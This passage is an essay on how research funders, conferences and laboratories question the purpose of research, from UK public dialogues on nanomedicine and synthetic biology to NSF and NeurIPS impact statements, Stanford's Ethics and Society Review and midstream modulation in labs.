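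However, the treaties' aims can conflict, so a determined official can find one to support almost anything. The treaties also have no authority outside the Union, and governments can agree on a bad goal. Rodríguez and Urueña's *Normative frameworks in dispute* describes a continuing tension in the Union's research policy between a "principle of innovation" and a "principle of democratisation".

The European Commission did not fully carry out either version. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021) recount in *An unfinished journey?* how officials turned responsible innovation into a set of headings carried over from an earlier programme, such as gender equality, open access and science education. They dropped another heading, governance, because it seemed too hard to put into practice. The remaining headings were worthwhile and easy to measure, but a project could satisfy them without anyone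 asking what it was for.

Von Schomberg wrote that account with two of the people behind the framework that names no ends. They favour goals such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, but leave open whether public discussion should seek agreement or bring out dissent. A funder could also take a middle course, using basic rights to rule out some projects and debate to choose among the rest. Basic rights would not help it rank a vaccine against a telescope, but they would stop a popular project from violating a minority's rights.

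### If one group stops, will a rival go on?

A funder may decide that a project is undesirable and still fear that a rival will do it. Vannevar Bush told President Truman that America could not again count on its allies to hold off an enemy while the country caught up. He also warned that countries that depend on others for basic science will fall behind in industry and trade (quoted in Tufts Now, 2025). AI companies now use a similar argument to defend their work.

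Some historical cases support this argument. Early in 1939 Szilard urged physicists to keep their results on fission from Nazi Germany, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. But rivals do sometimes stop together. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and scientists appear to have complied until a conference recommended safeguards the following year.

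Andy Stirling, who took part in the exercise on GM crops, objects to the idea of a race itself. In *Direction, Distribution and Diversity!* (2009) he argues that technologies can develop in many directions, although people often talk as if innovation ran along a single track on which a country can only lead or lag. A country that wants secure energy could work on reactors, wind turbines or better insulation, and leaving one of these to others does not mean it has fallen behind in general.

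Stirling's point is weaker where a rival's success would itself be dangerous, as with a new weapon. Even then, people who appeal to a race are claiming that the rival is working on the same thing, that it would succeed without our results, and that building the same thing is the best protection. Others can check these claims. The Soviet programme shows that a country can cheat on a treaty, but not that Americans would have been safer with germ weapons of their own than with vaccines and better detection.

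### Which research to ask about

Weinberg told Weisskopf that he had no argument with cheap discoveries, and cost is a sensible place to start when deciding which research to question. A huge programme takes money and gifted people that other fields could use, so it makes sense to ask about the alternatives. The case for asking is even stronger when a sponsor already has a use in mind, as with speech recognition, or when the results would be hard to reverse and would affect people who never agreed to them. Some inexpensive research should be questioned too, since an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily might cost little and endanger millions of people.

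Questions about purpose are least useful for small, safe projects that nobody intends to apply. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that no one had yet found a warlike purpose for the theory of numbers. Number theory later became the basis of much of the encryption that protects banks and armies, but asking Hardy about the purpose of his work would not have revealed this. For a project like his, a funder need only ask what question the research would answer. It should still ask how much to spend on pure mathematics as a whole and what else the money could fund.

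## Asking the public before money is committed

A funder can ask taxpayers as well as scientists how much to spend on a field and which parts of it to favour. British research councils have done so through public dialogue, a series of facilitated workshops in which members of the public discuss a field of research with its scientists and funders. Unlike respondents to an opinion poll, participants have time to learn about the subject and change their minds. The definition in *Public Dialogue Review* (Doubleday and Teubner, 2012) also includes a commitment by decision makers to consider the findings in ways that could make a material difference.

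In 2008 Britain's EPSRC consulted the public about nanotechnology in medicine just before it chose what to fund. Over the next two years it helped to run a larger dialogue on synthetic biology. Participants in the second dialogue asked more searching questions about purpose, but no particular funding decision depended on what they said.

### How the workshops run

Synthetic biology means designing biological parts, or redesigning existing ones, to do new jobs. In 2009, EPSRC and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC) commissioned a research company to run the dialogue. The company first interviewed 41 people with a professional interest, including scientists, regulators and campaigners. It then recruited 160 members of the public, 40 each in London, Newcastle, Edinburgh and North Wales. It published its session plans in TNS-BMRB's *Synthetic Biology Public Dialogues*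 (2010).

Recruiters filled quotas for sex, age, social class, faith and children at home. In each place they also chose one group by its attitudes or habits, such as keen environmentalists in London and people in Newcastle who took little part in community life. Anyone who attended all three workshops received £220. Quotas and payment help to stop enthusiasts and opponents from taking most of the places. Attendance fell only modestly, from 152 people at the first workshop to 129 at the third.

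Participants discussed the purpose of research from the start. On the first evening, before anyone had explained synthetic biology, they talked about where medicine and farming were heading and who was driving the changes. At the second workshop, actors performed the views of a scientist, an ethicist, a campaigner and a business person, using scripts based on the earlier interviews. Participants then discussed the scientists' motives and conflicts of interest when academics work with companies. At the third workshop, they considered particular uses, such as biofuels and microbes that clean up pollution, and facilitators gave them a card on other ways to meet the same need.

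Participants had rather little time to discuss alternatives. Groups had 55 minutes for each use to get through five cards and plot the risks against the benefits. TNS-BMRB's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue*, the full report, records that some participants would have spent the money on preventing pollution instead of developing microbes to remove it, but they could hardly have compared the costs of the two in an hour.

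Organisers can influence the answers in other ways. *The Future of Science Governance* (Chilvers and Macnaghten, 2011) collects several criticisms of the method. The sponsor usually sets the terms of the discussion. Talks, videos and handouts can leave people too little time to discuss the subject in their own way. Small groups tend towards agreement, which hides minority views. Organisers prefer people with no previous connection to the issue, and critics suspect that officials find such a public easier to manage.

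The sponsor's remit also limits these dialogues. Doubleday and Teubner point out that, however good the facilitators, participants are mostly asked to react to research as the answer to a social problem. An engineering council cannot hire nurses, for example, if a participant thinks a hospital needs them more than nanotechnology.

### The nanomedicine dialogue of 2008

EPSRC planned a "grand challenge", a large research programme aimed at a social need, on using nanotechnology in healthcare. Nanotechnology deals with materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across. The council said well in advance that the public would help choose the theme, as Soft Machines' *Grand challenges for UK nanotechnology* reported. Richard Jones, the physicist who writes the blog, advised EPSRC on nanotechnology and sat on the dialogue's steering committee, so much of what follows is an insider's account.

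The council offered £15 million for eight to ten three-year projects, and planned to spend about as much again on the best two to four (Corbyn, 2008, *Special deliveries get smaller*). This was too little to cover all of nanomedicine, so EPSRC consulted academics, doctors and companies, and arrived at six possible topics. In spring 2008 the research company BMRB put these to the public in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. According to Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, 88 people took part, 22 in each city, and each group met twice. Scientists, social scientists and EPSRC staff also attended, and many participants took the staff's presence as a sign that the council was serious.

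Participants saw good and bad in all six topics but had clear preferences.

| Possible use of nanotechnology | How participants received it |
|---|---|
| Preventing disease and diagnosing it early | First choice: people could use the information to change how they live |
| Delivering drugs to the right part of the body | Second choice: serious diseases could be treated with fewer side effects |
| Discovering new drugs | Lukewarm: drug companies seemed likely to benefit most |
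| Controlling germs, for example with surfaces that kill them | Lower priority |
| Materials that help the body to regenerate tissue | Lower priority |
| Devices that both diagnose and treat ("theranostics") | Greatest misgivings: the device might take control away from the patient |

These reactions were partly about who benefits. A man in London, whom Doubleday and Teubner quote from the dialogue's report, felt that the government was investing in science that was valuable to British industry, and wondered about the patient. Participants generally accepted that companies would be involved, but they wanted the public to get something worthwhile for its money. In *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008), Jones notes that they also rejected excessive caution because the field might stagnate.

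The objection to theranostics surprised the scientists, who had been excited by the idea. People were worried about one version, a small device inside the body that would measure chemical levels and adjust the treatment automatically. Yet advocates of theranostics promised to give patients more power, according to a review by Fisher, Boenink and colleagues (2012). One of its examples is a chip that lets people with bipolar disorder check their own lithium levels, which saves them four or five hospital visits a year. The chip gives patients information but doesn't act on their behalf, as the device discussed at the workshops would have. A research team could therefore have met much of the objection by leaving the adjustment to the patient or a doctor.

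Doubleday and Teubner report that EPSRC staff found the reasons behind the ranking more useful than the ranking itself. They also doubt that members of the public can sensibly divide a limited budget among many research areas. Some members of a separate citizens' forum on environmental change found it too hard to rank types of research.

In June 2008 EPSRC invited proposals on two themes, diagnostics and the targeted delivery of treatments. They were the public's first and second choices.

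### How much the public decided

Experts drew up the list of six options, and EPSRC's nanotechnology advisory team, about a dozen specialists from universities and industry, made the final recommendation. John Wand, who ran this area at EPSRC, simplified the process when he told Corbyn that the council had consulted on options "and this is what came out".

These advisers might have picked the same two themes without any workshops. Scientists around the world were already enthusiastic about both, and a patient and a pharmacologist would each have reason to want cancer drugs with fewer side effects. The advisers' own ranking from before the dialogue would be the best evidence, but Jones's accounts don't include one. He does say that the public gave EPSRC something to think about that was not obvious, probably theranostics. The public probably hurt the chances of theranostics and made the advisers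 more confident in two themes that were already strong.

The disputed headline appeared in the magazine *Times Higher Education*, which published Corbyn's *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public* (2008) in August. EPSRC's nanotechnology manager, Liam Blackwell, objected that the council had set priorities for one call and still accepted proposals in every area of nanotechnology within its remit, which it would judge on their quality (Blackwell). In the comments on Soft Machines, Jones called the headline the opposite of the truth, since participants had strongly supported nanomedicine. The magazine's editor, Ann Mroz, answered that the article made it abundantly clear that the decision covered only one programme.

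The article made that fairly clear, but its headline did not. Researchers in theranostics lost the chance to compete for a dedicated fund but could still apply for ordinary grants. EPSRC also later supported work under that name. In an evaluation for the council, Technopolis (2024) lists a project called "Photonic Pathogen Theranostics", which uses images to guide light treatment of bacterial and fungal infections. The project shows that the council never closed the field to funding. It doesn't show that EPSRC had forgotten what people said in 2008, because the treatment is very different from an automatic implant.

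Choosing a theme also left open how the research would serve the public. Wilkins (2011) counted ten EPSRC nanomedicine grants in 2008, worth £16.2 million, probably those from this call. Chemistry World reported that a later round under the same healthcare challenge went to seven projects led by businesses. EPSRC's chief executive, David Delpy, praised the approach for supporting economic growth as well as healthcare (Bdaily, 2012). Participants had not objected to companies as such. But whether the public got good value would depend on matters such as the price of the products, which choosing between diagnosis and drug delivery does not settle.

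Blackwell promised to tell applicants and reviewers about the participants' hopes and concerns. Jack Stilgoe, then at the think tank Demos, welcomed the exercise but told Corbyn that the real test would be how different the research projects looked. A later section discusses that test.

### Synthetic biology and the five questions

The synthetic biology dialogue dealt with purpose much more directly. Participants had five main questions for researchers: what the purpose of the work was, why they wanted to do it, what they would gain from it, what else it would do, and how they knew they were right. Under the categories in Stilgoe and colleagues' table, the first three questions are about purpose, the fourth is about the product and the fifth is about process. None is about alternatives, although the organisers had provided a card on the subject.

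Participants cared about motives because they thought that curiosity and the pressure to publish could lead scientists to focus on good outcomes, take shortcuts and miss risks. They also noticed that scientists tended to describe their own work as routine but the field as transformative, which makes it hard to say who should think about the transformation.

Their support came with conditions. They were willing to back biofuels made from farm waste, for instance, but not ones that would take land or water from food crops. They preferred microbes that stay inside a factory to microbes released into the environment. They feared that large companies would patent improved crops and keep poor countries dependent on the West. BBSRC and EPSRC could have written a funding call around any of these points.

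The chief executives of BBSRC and EPSRC replied by letter in November 2010 (BBSRC and EPSRC, 2010). They promised to share the findings, help researchers reflect on their motives and keep the discussion going. They also said they would look into ways of using more public input, perhaps by convening citizens' panels before committing money to any particular line of research.

The councils later published a list of what had followed (BBSRC and EPSRC's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue*), much of it about how researchers apply for money and how the councils train them. BBSRC began asking all applicants to consider ethical and social issues when they applied, instead of later (see the next section on the history of grant forms), and put the five questions into a training course. EPSRC and the Economic and Social Research Council commissioned Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, two of the three people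 who wrote the AREA framework, to work out how councils and researchers could consider new technologies earlier.

The dialogue also affected later calls for proposals. Applicants to the Joint Synthetic Biology Initiative, which offered up to £2.4 million, had to explain how they would deal with social and ethical concerns, and the leaders of the winning projects could attend a workshop on the subject. These measures changed what applicants had to consider, but not necessarily what they studied. The councils' list includes no line of research that they dropped, started or redirected because of the dialogue. It also does not mention a citizens' panel of the kind they had suggested, though it does mention later dialogues on bioenergy and on one of BBSRC's priorities. BBSRC had considered asking the public to help redesign its application process, but did not find this practical at the time.

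Doubleday and Teubner reach a similar judgment. They credit the synthetic biology dialogue with affecting the councils as organisations, and the nanomedicine dialogue with also affecting a funding call. Writing in 2012, they warned that some effects might be slow to appear. Researchers who have thought about the five questions might also choose different projects without telling anyone why. The University of Cambridge still quotes the questions in its discussion of public trust in engineering biology.

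Timing explains much of the difference between the two dialogues. By the time the synthetic biology report appeared, the councils had set up seven research networks and a centre at Imperial College London. Participants could comment on a field the councils had decided to build, but they had no list of competing programmes to choose from. The social research on the synthetic human genome has the same problem.

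Funders are tempted to hold these discussions late. In the interviews that BBSRC and EPSRC's *Summary* describes, they expected public engagement to be simpler once the field was better established and its uses more tangible. They were probably right, but by then the field would also be harder to change, which is Collingridge's dilemma of control again. Some scientists worried instead about how much influence, if any, the public should have over funding priorities.

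### What seventeen dialogues had in common

Stilgoe and colleagues built their table of questions using Chilvers and Macnaghten's review of 17 dialogues backed by Sciencewise, a government programme that helps public bodies consult people about science. The 17 included the synthetic biology dialogue but not the nanomedicine one. Their subjects ranged from stem cells to the police use of DNA, and five concerns kept coming up.

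- Purpose: people were ambivalent about the reasons for research and the motives behind it. They were happiest with work that aimed to cure disease or improve health.
- Trust: they often doubted that the government would act in the public interest, especially where it seemed close to industry.
- Inclusion: they felt shut out of decisions about which science gets money.
- Speed and direction: they feared that research was moving faster than regulators could follow, and towards a future that nobody had properly discussed.
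- Fairness: they wanted to know who would get the benefits and who would bear the risks. In their summary, Chilvers and Macnaghten instead give the fifth concern as a scientific culture that discourages researchers from voicing doubts, but Macnaghten and Chilvers (2014), in *The future of science governance*, settled on equity.

Doubleday and Teubner found much the same. In four of the six dialogues they studied most closely, participants wanted research to focus on social needs. Doubleday and Teubner acknowledge that some of this agreement may come from the organisers asking similar questions in similar workshops. Macnaghten also advised on the synthetic biology dialogue and sat on an EPSRC panel on societal issues, so the organisers and reviewers of these exercises overlapped to some extent.

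Chilvers and Macnaghten then looked at how institutions were responding to public concerns in genomics, nanotechnology and climate science. They concluded that institutions had at least partly dealt with concerns about inclusion, but saw less sign of a response to concerns about purpose or the speed of innovation. On inclusion, for example, the Food Standards Agency put at least one lay member on each of its ten advisory committees, and the Human Genetics Commission consulted a panel of more than 100 people with direct experience of genetic disorders.

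Such steps may be more common because an organisation can take them without reconsidering its goals. It can add a lay member to a committee by its next meeting, but if it admits that a programme has the wrong purpose, it may have to disappoint researchers, companies and ministers who have already made plans. This explanation is plausible, but the review did not test it.

The finding is a broad judgment. Chilvers and Macnaghten did not follow each of the 17 dialogues to see what its sponsor did next, so they can't say how often a concern about purpose changed a budget. In a later paper, they add 40 interviews with senior figures in British science policy and describe the institutions' responses as "highly partial".

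Uninvited protest may have influenced research more than most of the workshops did. Chilvers and Macnaghten cite work by the sociologist Brian Wynne, who traced how opposition to GM crops indirectly affected British plant science. BBSRC and others reflected on why people objected, and a 2004 review of crop science put new emphasis on breeding plants for the public good. Research strategy moved from a narrow focus on genetic modification to a wider range of methods. This changed what scientists studied, but it followed years of bitter argument, and the effect of the protests is difficult to separate from other influences at the time.

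Wand said EPSRC was keen to make sure that nanotechnology had public support, to avoid a repeat of the argument over GM crops. A funder with this motive may listen carefully, but it has less reason to ask the public about a dubious project if nobody is likely to protest against it.

### When a dialogue can steer money

Doubleday and Teubner found that a dialogue's influence depended less on the exact workshop method than on the organisation that commissioned it. The organisation had to plan the dialogue around a specific decision, and senior managers and researchers had to support it openly. It also needed good advisers to oversee the work and staff who could learn from the results. Above all, the decision-makers had to take part or at least watch, as they did in every dialogue that had a positive effect.

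Spending more did not guarantee more influence over funding. The synthetic biology dialogue cost £334,000, while the citizens' forum on environmental change cost £30,000 and, according to Doubleday and Teubner, helped shape a funding call. They were reviewing the councils' dialogues for the councils, and Doubleday had worked on the nanomedicine one, so they had some reason to judge them favourably, but their explanation fits the two main cases well.

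Meeting their conditions is enough for a dialogue to affect an organisation, but the effect might only be a new form or training course. To influence where money goes, the dialogue also needs a decision that is still open and options that the funder would be willing to pay for. EPSRC had both in the spring of 2008. The funder should say beforehand who will decide and what other advice they will hear, and afterwards explain which of the public's conditions it accepted and why it rejected the rest. Participants in the synthetic biology dialogue feared that the councils would ignore them, and wanted the councils to come back and explain how they had met the participants' conditions.

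Consulting the public is easier when the decision is narrow, but a narrow decision leaves out much of the question of purpose. The nanomedicine participants could choose between six uses of nanotechnology because EPSRC had already decided that the money would go to nanotechnology. A council could ask the broader question by starting with a need. For example, it might ask how engineers could help hospitals detect infections sooner, and weigh nanotechnology against cheaper tests or better software. It would have to do this before promising the money to one group of researchers.

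No council could consult the public this way for every grant. Jones said the nanomedicine exercise had been slow and expensive, and he did not expect EPSRC to repeat it for each funding decision. It makes most sense for large programmes, where the workshops cost little compared with the funding at stake and the funder has not yet chosen the technology.

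## Asking in writing: grant forms and impact statements

A public dialogue costs too much for an ordinary grant, but a funder can ask every applicant to write a paragraph about what the work is for. A conference can ask the same of anyone who wants to publish a paper. This is the cheapest way to raise the question, but it also makes it easiest for researchers to answer without thinking, because they write such paragraphs all the time and soon learn what will be accepted.

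How well written questions work depends largely on their design. Free text lets applicants explain what is unusual about their project, but also lets them leave out whatever is awkward. Fixed questions are harder to dodge, though a busy applicant may just tick the boxes. A team can still change the study if it writes its statement when it applies, but not at publication, when the work is finished. BBSRC moved its ethical questions to the application stage after the synthetic biology dialogue. If reviewers score the statement, applicants will take more trouble over it but will also have a reason to exaggerate. A poor answer matters little unless somebody can withhold funding or publication.

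The table compares three schemes. They belong to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the AI conference NeurIPS, and Stanford University.

| | NSF's broader impacts criterion | NeurIPS impact statement, 2020 | Stanford's Ethics and Society Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When researchers write | With the grant application | With the finished paper | With the grant application |
| What they write about | Benefits to society | Good and bad consequences | Risks to society and ways to reduce them |
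| Format | Free text | Free text, or "not applicable" | Free text in two set parts |
| Score | Counts towards an overall rating | None | Panel's private rating of its concern |
| Power | Can cost an applicant the grant | Reviewers could refer a paper to ethics experts | No money until the review ends |

Researchers in all three schemes write mainly about consequences, which Stilgoe and colleagues would class as a product question. They don't have to say what they stand to gain or what else the money could pay for.

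### The American broader impacts criterion

Since 1997, NSF has judged proposals on two criteria, intellectual merit (how the work would advance its field) and broader impacts (how it would benefit society). According to UC Davis' *NSF Update*, NSF has emphasised seven areas of benefit since Congress passed a law on the subject in 2010.

An applicant can do well on broader impacts without giving a reason for the research. For example, a physicist might promise to visit schools or recruit a wider range of students. That may be worth doing, but equally so alongside a different experiment. Applicants also have little reason to mention harm. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points out that funders such as NSF word their criteria almost entirely in terms of public benefit and social need.

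When the National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF's policy, reviewed the system, 61% of the NSF staff who answered a survey said they gave more weight to intellectual merit, and 5% said they gave more to broader impacts. Almost all (96%) found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% said so of broader impacts. Fewer than 250 people answered each question, but NSF had been trying to clear up the confusion for years. Richards, in *Merit Review Under Review*, described an earlier revision as an attempt to deal with a "murky" notion.

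The Board's report, dated 17 December 2025 in COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, recommended keeping both criteria and renaming the second "Societal Benefits". ASTC, an association of science museums, has since argued that giving broader impacts full consideration would help NSF attract and select proposals that put public benefit first. It thinks NSF could carry out many of the Board's recommendations by changing its culture and everyday practice, without a new policy.

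NSF has kept the criterion, but each government can change what counts as a benefit. NSF recently revised its guidance on broadening participation to fit the current administration's priorities, and UC Davis now advises applicants on how to propose such work and still win funding. The Board's report stresses economic competitiveness and national security. In September 2026 NSF also said, sensibly, that calls for discovery-focused research would not require applicants to address later-stage development (Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*).

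NSF is also rewriting its whole guide for applicants. It received more than 3,000 comments on the first draft and was still taking comments on the second in late November (FASEB, *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology*, 2026). UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the British research councils, had already gone further in 2020, when it stopped requiring a separate impact plan with each application.

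### What AI researchers write

Older AI papers show how much researchers said about social need when nobody required them to. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and a similar conference, ICML, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Sixty-eight mentioned no social need. Seventeen named one without explaining how the work would help meet it, eleven gave some explanation, and four made a rigorous case. Only two mentioned that the work might do harm, while 96 presented good performance as a merit.

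Some authors probably had a social purpose but left it out, because conference papers are short and their readers are other specialists. Birhane and colleagues also chose the papers for their influence, so the figures may not hold for the whole field. The coding looks fairly reliable, since pairs of readers checked 40 of the papers and largely agreed.

*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025), a newer and much larger study, used software to classify about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. The main research question concerned a social issue in 12% of them. The share was 8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers, and 35% for teams that included someone from the social sciences or humanities. The emphasis on social concerns rose and fell over the decade without a clear trend. These figures can't be compared directly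 with the older ones, because a paper on a purely technical question may still explain what need it serves. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic labelling on the papers they studied and found that it missed the subtler cases.

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, good and bad, in a statement that did not count towards the page limit. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found an average length of 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was highest among theory papers, at 25%, and lowest among papers on the social aspects of machine learning, at 1%. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on the statement.

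The statements contained, on average, 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, but a close reading of 300 statements also found that some authors left out harms or denied that there were any. Some seem to have mistaken the section for the kind of impact statement funders want, which is mostly about benefits.

A few authors used the freedom well. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis, and the statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. But these are consequences of the model, and a reader could learn much about them without learning why OpenAI wanted to build it.

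NeurIPS dropped the separate section after one year and replaced it with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether the paper discussed possible negative impacts on society. The organisers said authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. NeurIPS still used a checklist in 2026. One year was too short to show what the original requirement could have achieved, since authors had few examples to follow.

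ICML later began requiring a statement too, and still did in 2026. It also gave authors a ready-made version for routine work, which *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) reproduces. Authors who use this version state that their paper aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to think before using it, because the statement will be visible if a reviewer later raises an ethical concern.

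Such concerns rarely change the research by that stage. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced 446 papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics review at a third large conference, ICLR. All had been withdrawn by their authors or rejected, and later reappeared in public. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant to the concern, and in 153 they had mostly changed the wording. Only 76 papers, or 17%, had new methods or procedures, such as removing names from data or adding a safety test. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection.

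The study would have missed anyone who gave up a project because of a flag, so the real effect may be larger. The flags were also about ethical risks, not the purpose of the research. A researcher who won't change a dataset after the experiments are finished is even less likely to reconsider the project's purpose.

### Stanford's condition on funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review asks the question before researchers receive funding. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues designed and ran the review, and *ESR* (2021) describes its first year with a large AI institute at the university. University ethics boards in America protect the people who take part in a study, but under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its results. The review was meant to fill that gap.

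Applicants send a statement with their proposal. In the first part they describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second they set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the study's design follows them. The institute first uses scientific merit to choose which proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics, from fields as different as anthropology and medicine, then read each statement. They can accept it, ask for changes or recommend against funding. The institute makes the final decision, but it does not release the money until they have finished.

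One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system that tried to keep students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room and to test them with a diverse range of students. Another team, developing a sensor for workplace stress, had said only that it would take privacy seriously. After several exchanges, it agreed to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper about the project.

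The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for a further response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, in which 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research and all were willing to go through it again.

These are good results for a written exercise, but they rely on the researchers' own reports, and the people who ran the review also published the evaluation. A few participants said they had applied to the programme because of the review, so the group may have been unusually sympathetic. The review also influenced how the projects were done rather than why. The panel did ask who might lose from an AI tutor, which is close to asking about its purpose. But the institute had already picked the project, so the panel had no reason to compare it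 with alternatives such as paying for more human tutors.

### How to recognise an empty answer

The clearest sign is text that would fit any other project. "Economic growth" and "grand challenges" are typical phrases, and ORBIT's grid suggests them as prompts. In a more extreme case, an online version of *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write their own software tools, has the template's instructions, including the stock sentence, in place of an impact statement.

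But an empty answer can also be long and careful. Many conferences now expect authors to disclose how they used AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found the same disclosure, word for word, in 95 papers submitted to ICLR. It contained all the details a reader would want, but it can hardly have been accurate for 95 different projects. AI tools can now write a different fluent paragraph for each application, so searching for repeated text will catch fewer empty answers than it used to.

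Another sign is that a statement names a benefit but not who would receive it. *Data Efficacy for Language Model Training* (2025), which proposes a better order in which to feed text to a model, promises "substantial positive societal impacts" and mentions education and healthcare, but does not say which pupils or patients would benefit. The same statement also claims that the method would let researchers with little money train better models, which is more useful because someone could check it by finding out who uses the method.

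An application that mentions no other way to meet the need is harder to interpret. The applicant may not have considered an alternative, but applicants to the schemes described here weren't asked for one. A funder that wants the comparison has to request it. A very short answer doesn't prove that the author was careless, either. "Not applicable" may be the honest reply from someone who proves theorems, and it is better than an invented link to healthcare.

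Another warning sign is a risk that the author raises only to dismiss. Bernstein and colleagues often saw researchers do this in Stanford's early statements, by naming a problem and then arguing that it was unlikely. The panel responded by adding the second part of the form, where teams explain what they would do about each risk. A similar change might work for purpose. A funder could ask applicants both to state a benefit and to explain what they have done in the design to make sure that the intended people receive it.

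ICML has tried to reduce the incentive to hide bad news by asking reviewers, in its 2026 review form, to reward authors who are open about possible harm (the form is reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). Nobody appears to have tested whether this produces franker statements, or compared different forms on similar groups of applicants. The best evidence still comes from Stanford, where the form was only part of the method. Someone from another field read each answer and could ask a follow-up question before the researchers received the money.

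## Asking in the laboratory: first- and second-order reflexivity

Stanford's reviewers could ask a team a few follow-up questions before its project began, but an outsider who joins the laboratory can keep asking for months, while the researchers are still deciding what to do next. This takes far more time than a form, but it is harder to give a vague answer to someone who watched the experiment.

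### How midstream modulation works

The American researcher Erik Fisher developed a widely used method, midstream modulation, during nearly three years in one laboratory. In this method, a social scientist or ethicist spends time in a laboratory, goes to its meetings and regularly interviews researchers about their decisions. "Midstream" is the stage after funders have chosen a project and before anyone regulates or sells the results. "Modulation" means adjusting the work bit by bit.

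Together they break each decision down under four headings: the opportunity (what there is to decide), the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the outcome. *What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) shows why this can be useful. A doctoral student in Delft had an opportunity to add a gene from another species to a microbe. His alternatives were a human gene and a mouse gene, and either would have worked. The considerations he discussed with his supervisors were technical, such as how well the gene's product would work and whether the DNA was easy to get. The outcome was that he chose the mouse gene. But he told Schuurbiers, when they went over the decision, that he was uneasy about putting "a piece of human in a micro-organism". His unease had apparently influenced the choice, yet he and his supervisors had not discussed it.

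The outsider writes up the decision and brings it to a later meeting, where the researcher can correct the record and say what has changed. *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) describes three stages. At first, the researcher pays little attention to how colleagues, money and habits influence their decisions. Then the researcher begins to notice these influences, and may finally take them into account deliberately in the next decision. Researchers do not always reach this last stage, since they can notice an influence without acting on it.

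### What makes reflection second-order

Schuurbiers wanted to know whether the method could get researchers to examine their goals as well as their techniques. He took his distinction between first- and second-order learning mainly from the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Sjoerd Zwart, who had set it out in 2009. Second-order learning happens only when people question their own values and background theories.

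A conversation about ethics can therefore be entirely first-order. A student who asks whether the laboratory is following its safety rules raises a moral question but takes the rules for granted. Asking why the rules exist, or what the research is for, would be second-order.

The sociologist Brian Wynne, who had written about similar ideas in the 1990s, gives an example about scientific method in *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa* (2011). Researchers practise first-order reflexivity when they compare two experiments to decide which should come first. They practise second-order reflexivity when they ask whether precise control is always a sign of good science, since a messier experiment might be closer to real conditions. Wynne also includes questions about the outside forces that shape a laboratory's routines. He warns that without such questions, researchers may reflect a good deal and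 still only reinforce the commercial interests behind their work.

### Eight students in Delft and Tempe

Schuurbiers used the method at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands in autumn 2008, and at Arizona State University in Tempe the following spring. Eight doctoral students in molecular biology took part. The Delft groups worked mainly on microbes that make industrial chemicals from renewable materials, and the Tempe groups on bacteria that might one day supply energy. He questioned four of the students, two in each city, for twelve weeks, and spent eight to twelve hours a week in their laboratories. He interviewed the other four, a comparison group, only at the beginning and end.

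He usually started with whatever a student was doing at the time. Asking whether someone would repeat a test could lead to a discussion of money, a supervisor's expectations or how scientists know that a result is reliable. He also asked wider questions, such as whether the student's research benefited society, whether it should, and why anyone would raise hopes in a grant proposal that they might not be able to fulfil. He drew a diagram of each project and kept revising it with the student.

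Most of the practical results were first-order. One Delft student found a mistake in a calculation about a protein that carries molecules into or out of a cell. He said that explaining his work to Schuurbiers had forced him to think, but that preparing for a work meeting had too, so the method was only partly responsible. A student in Tempe saw from the diagram of his project how much he had taken on, and concluded that he needed to choose which lines of research to drop. The same student had been testing chemicals one at a time to find the one that his cells used as a signal. Schuurbiers suggested looking for it in a sample where the cells were already communicating, and the student thought that might be worth trying.

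The clearest change was in safety. Several students wore two layers of gloves to keep a toxic chemical off their skin, then opened cupboards without removing the outer pair. When Schuurbiers mentioned this in a talk to the group, it started an argument about safety rules, including the laboratory coat rule, which nobody seemed to follow. A few days later he heard that several people were wearing their coats again. One of them had long meant to but had expected raised eyebrows, and finally did so after seeing a colleague in a coat.

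These are useful results, but a laboratory can become safer and better organised without anyone asking whether its research is worth doing. The second-order conversations came closer to that question.

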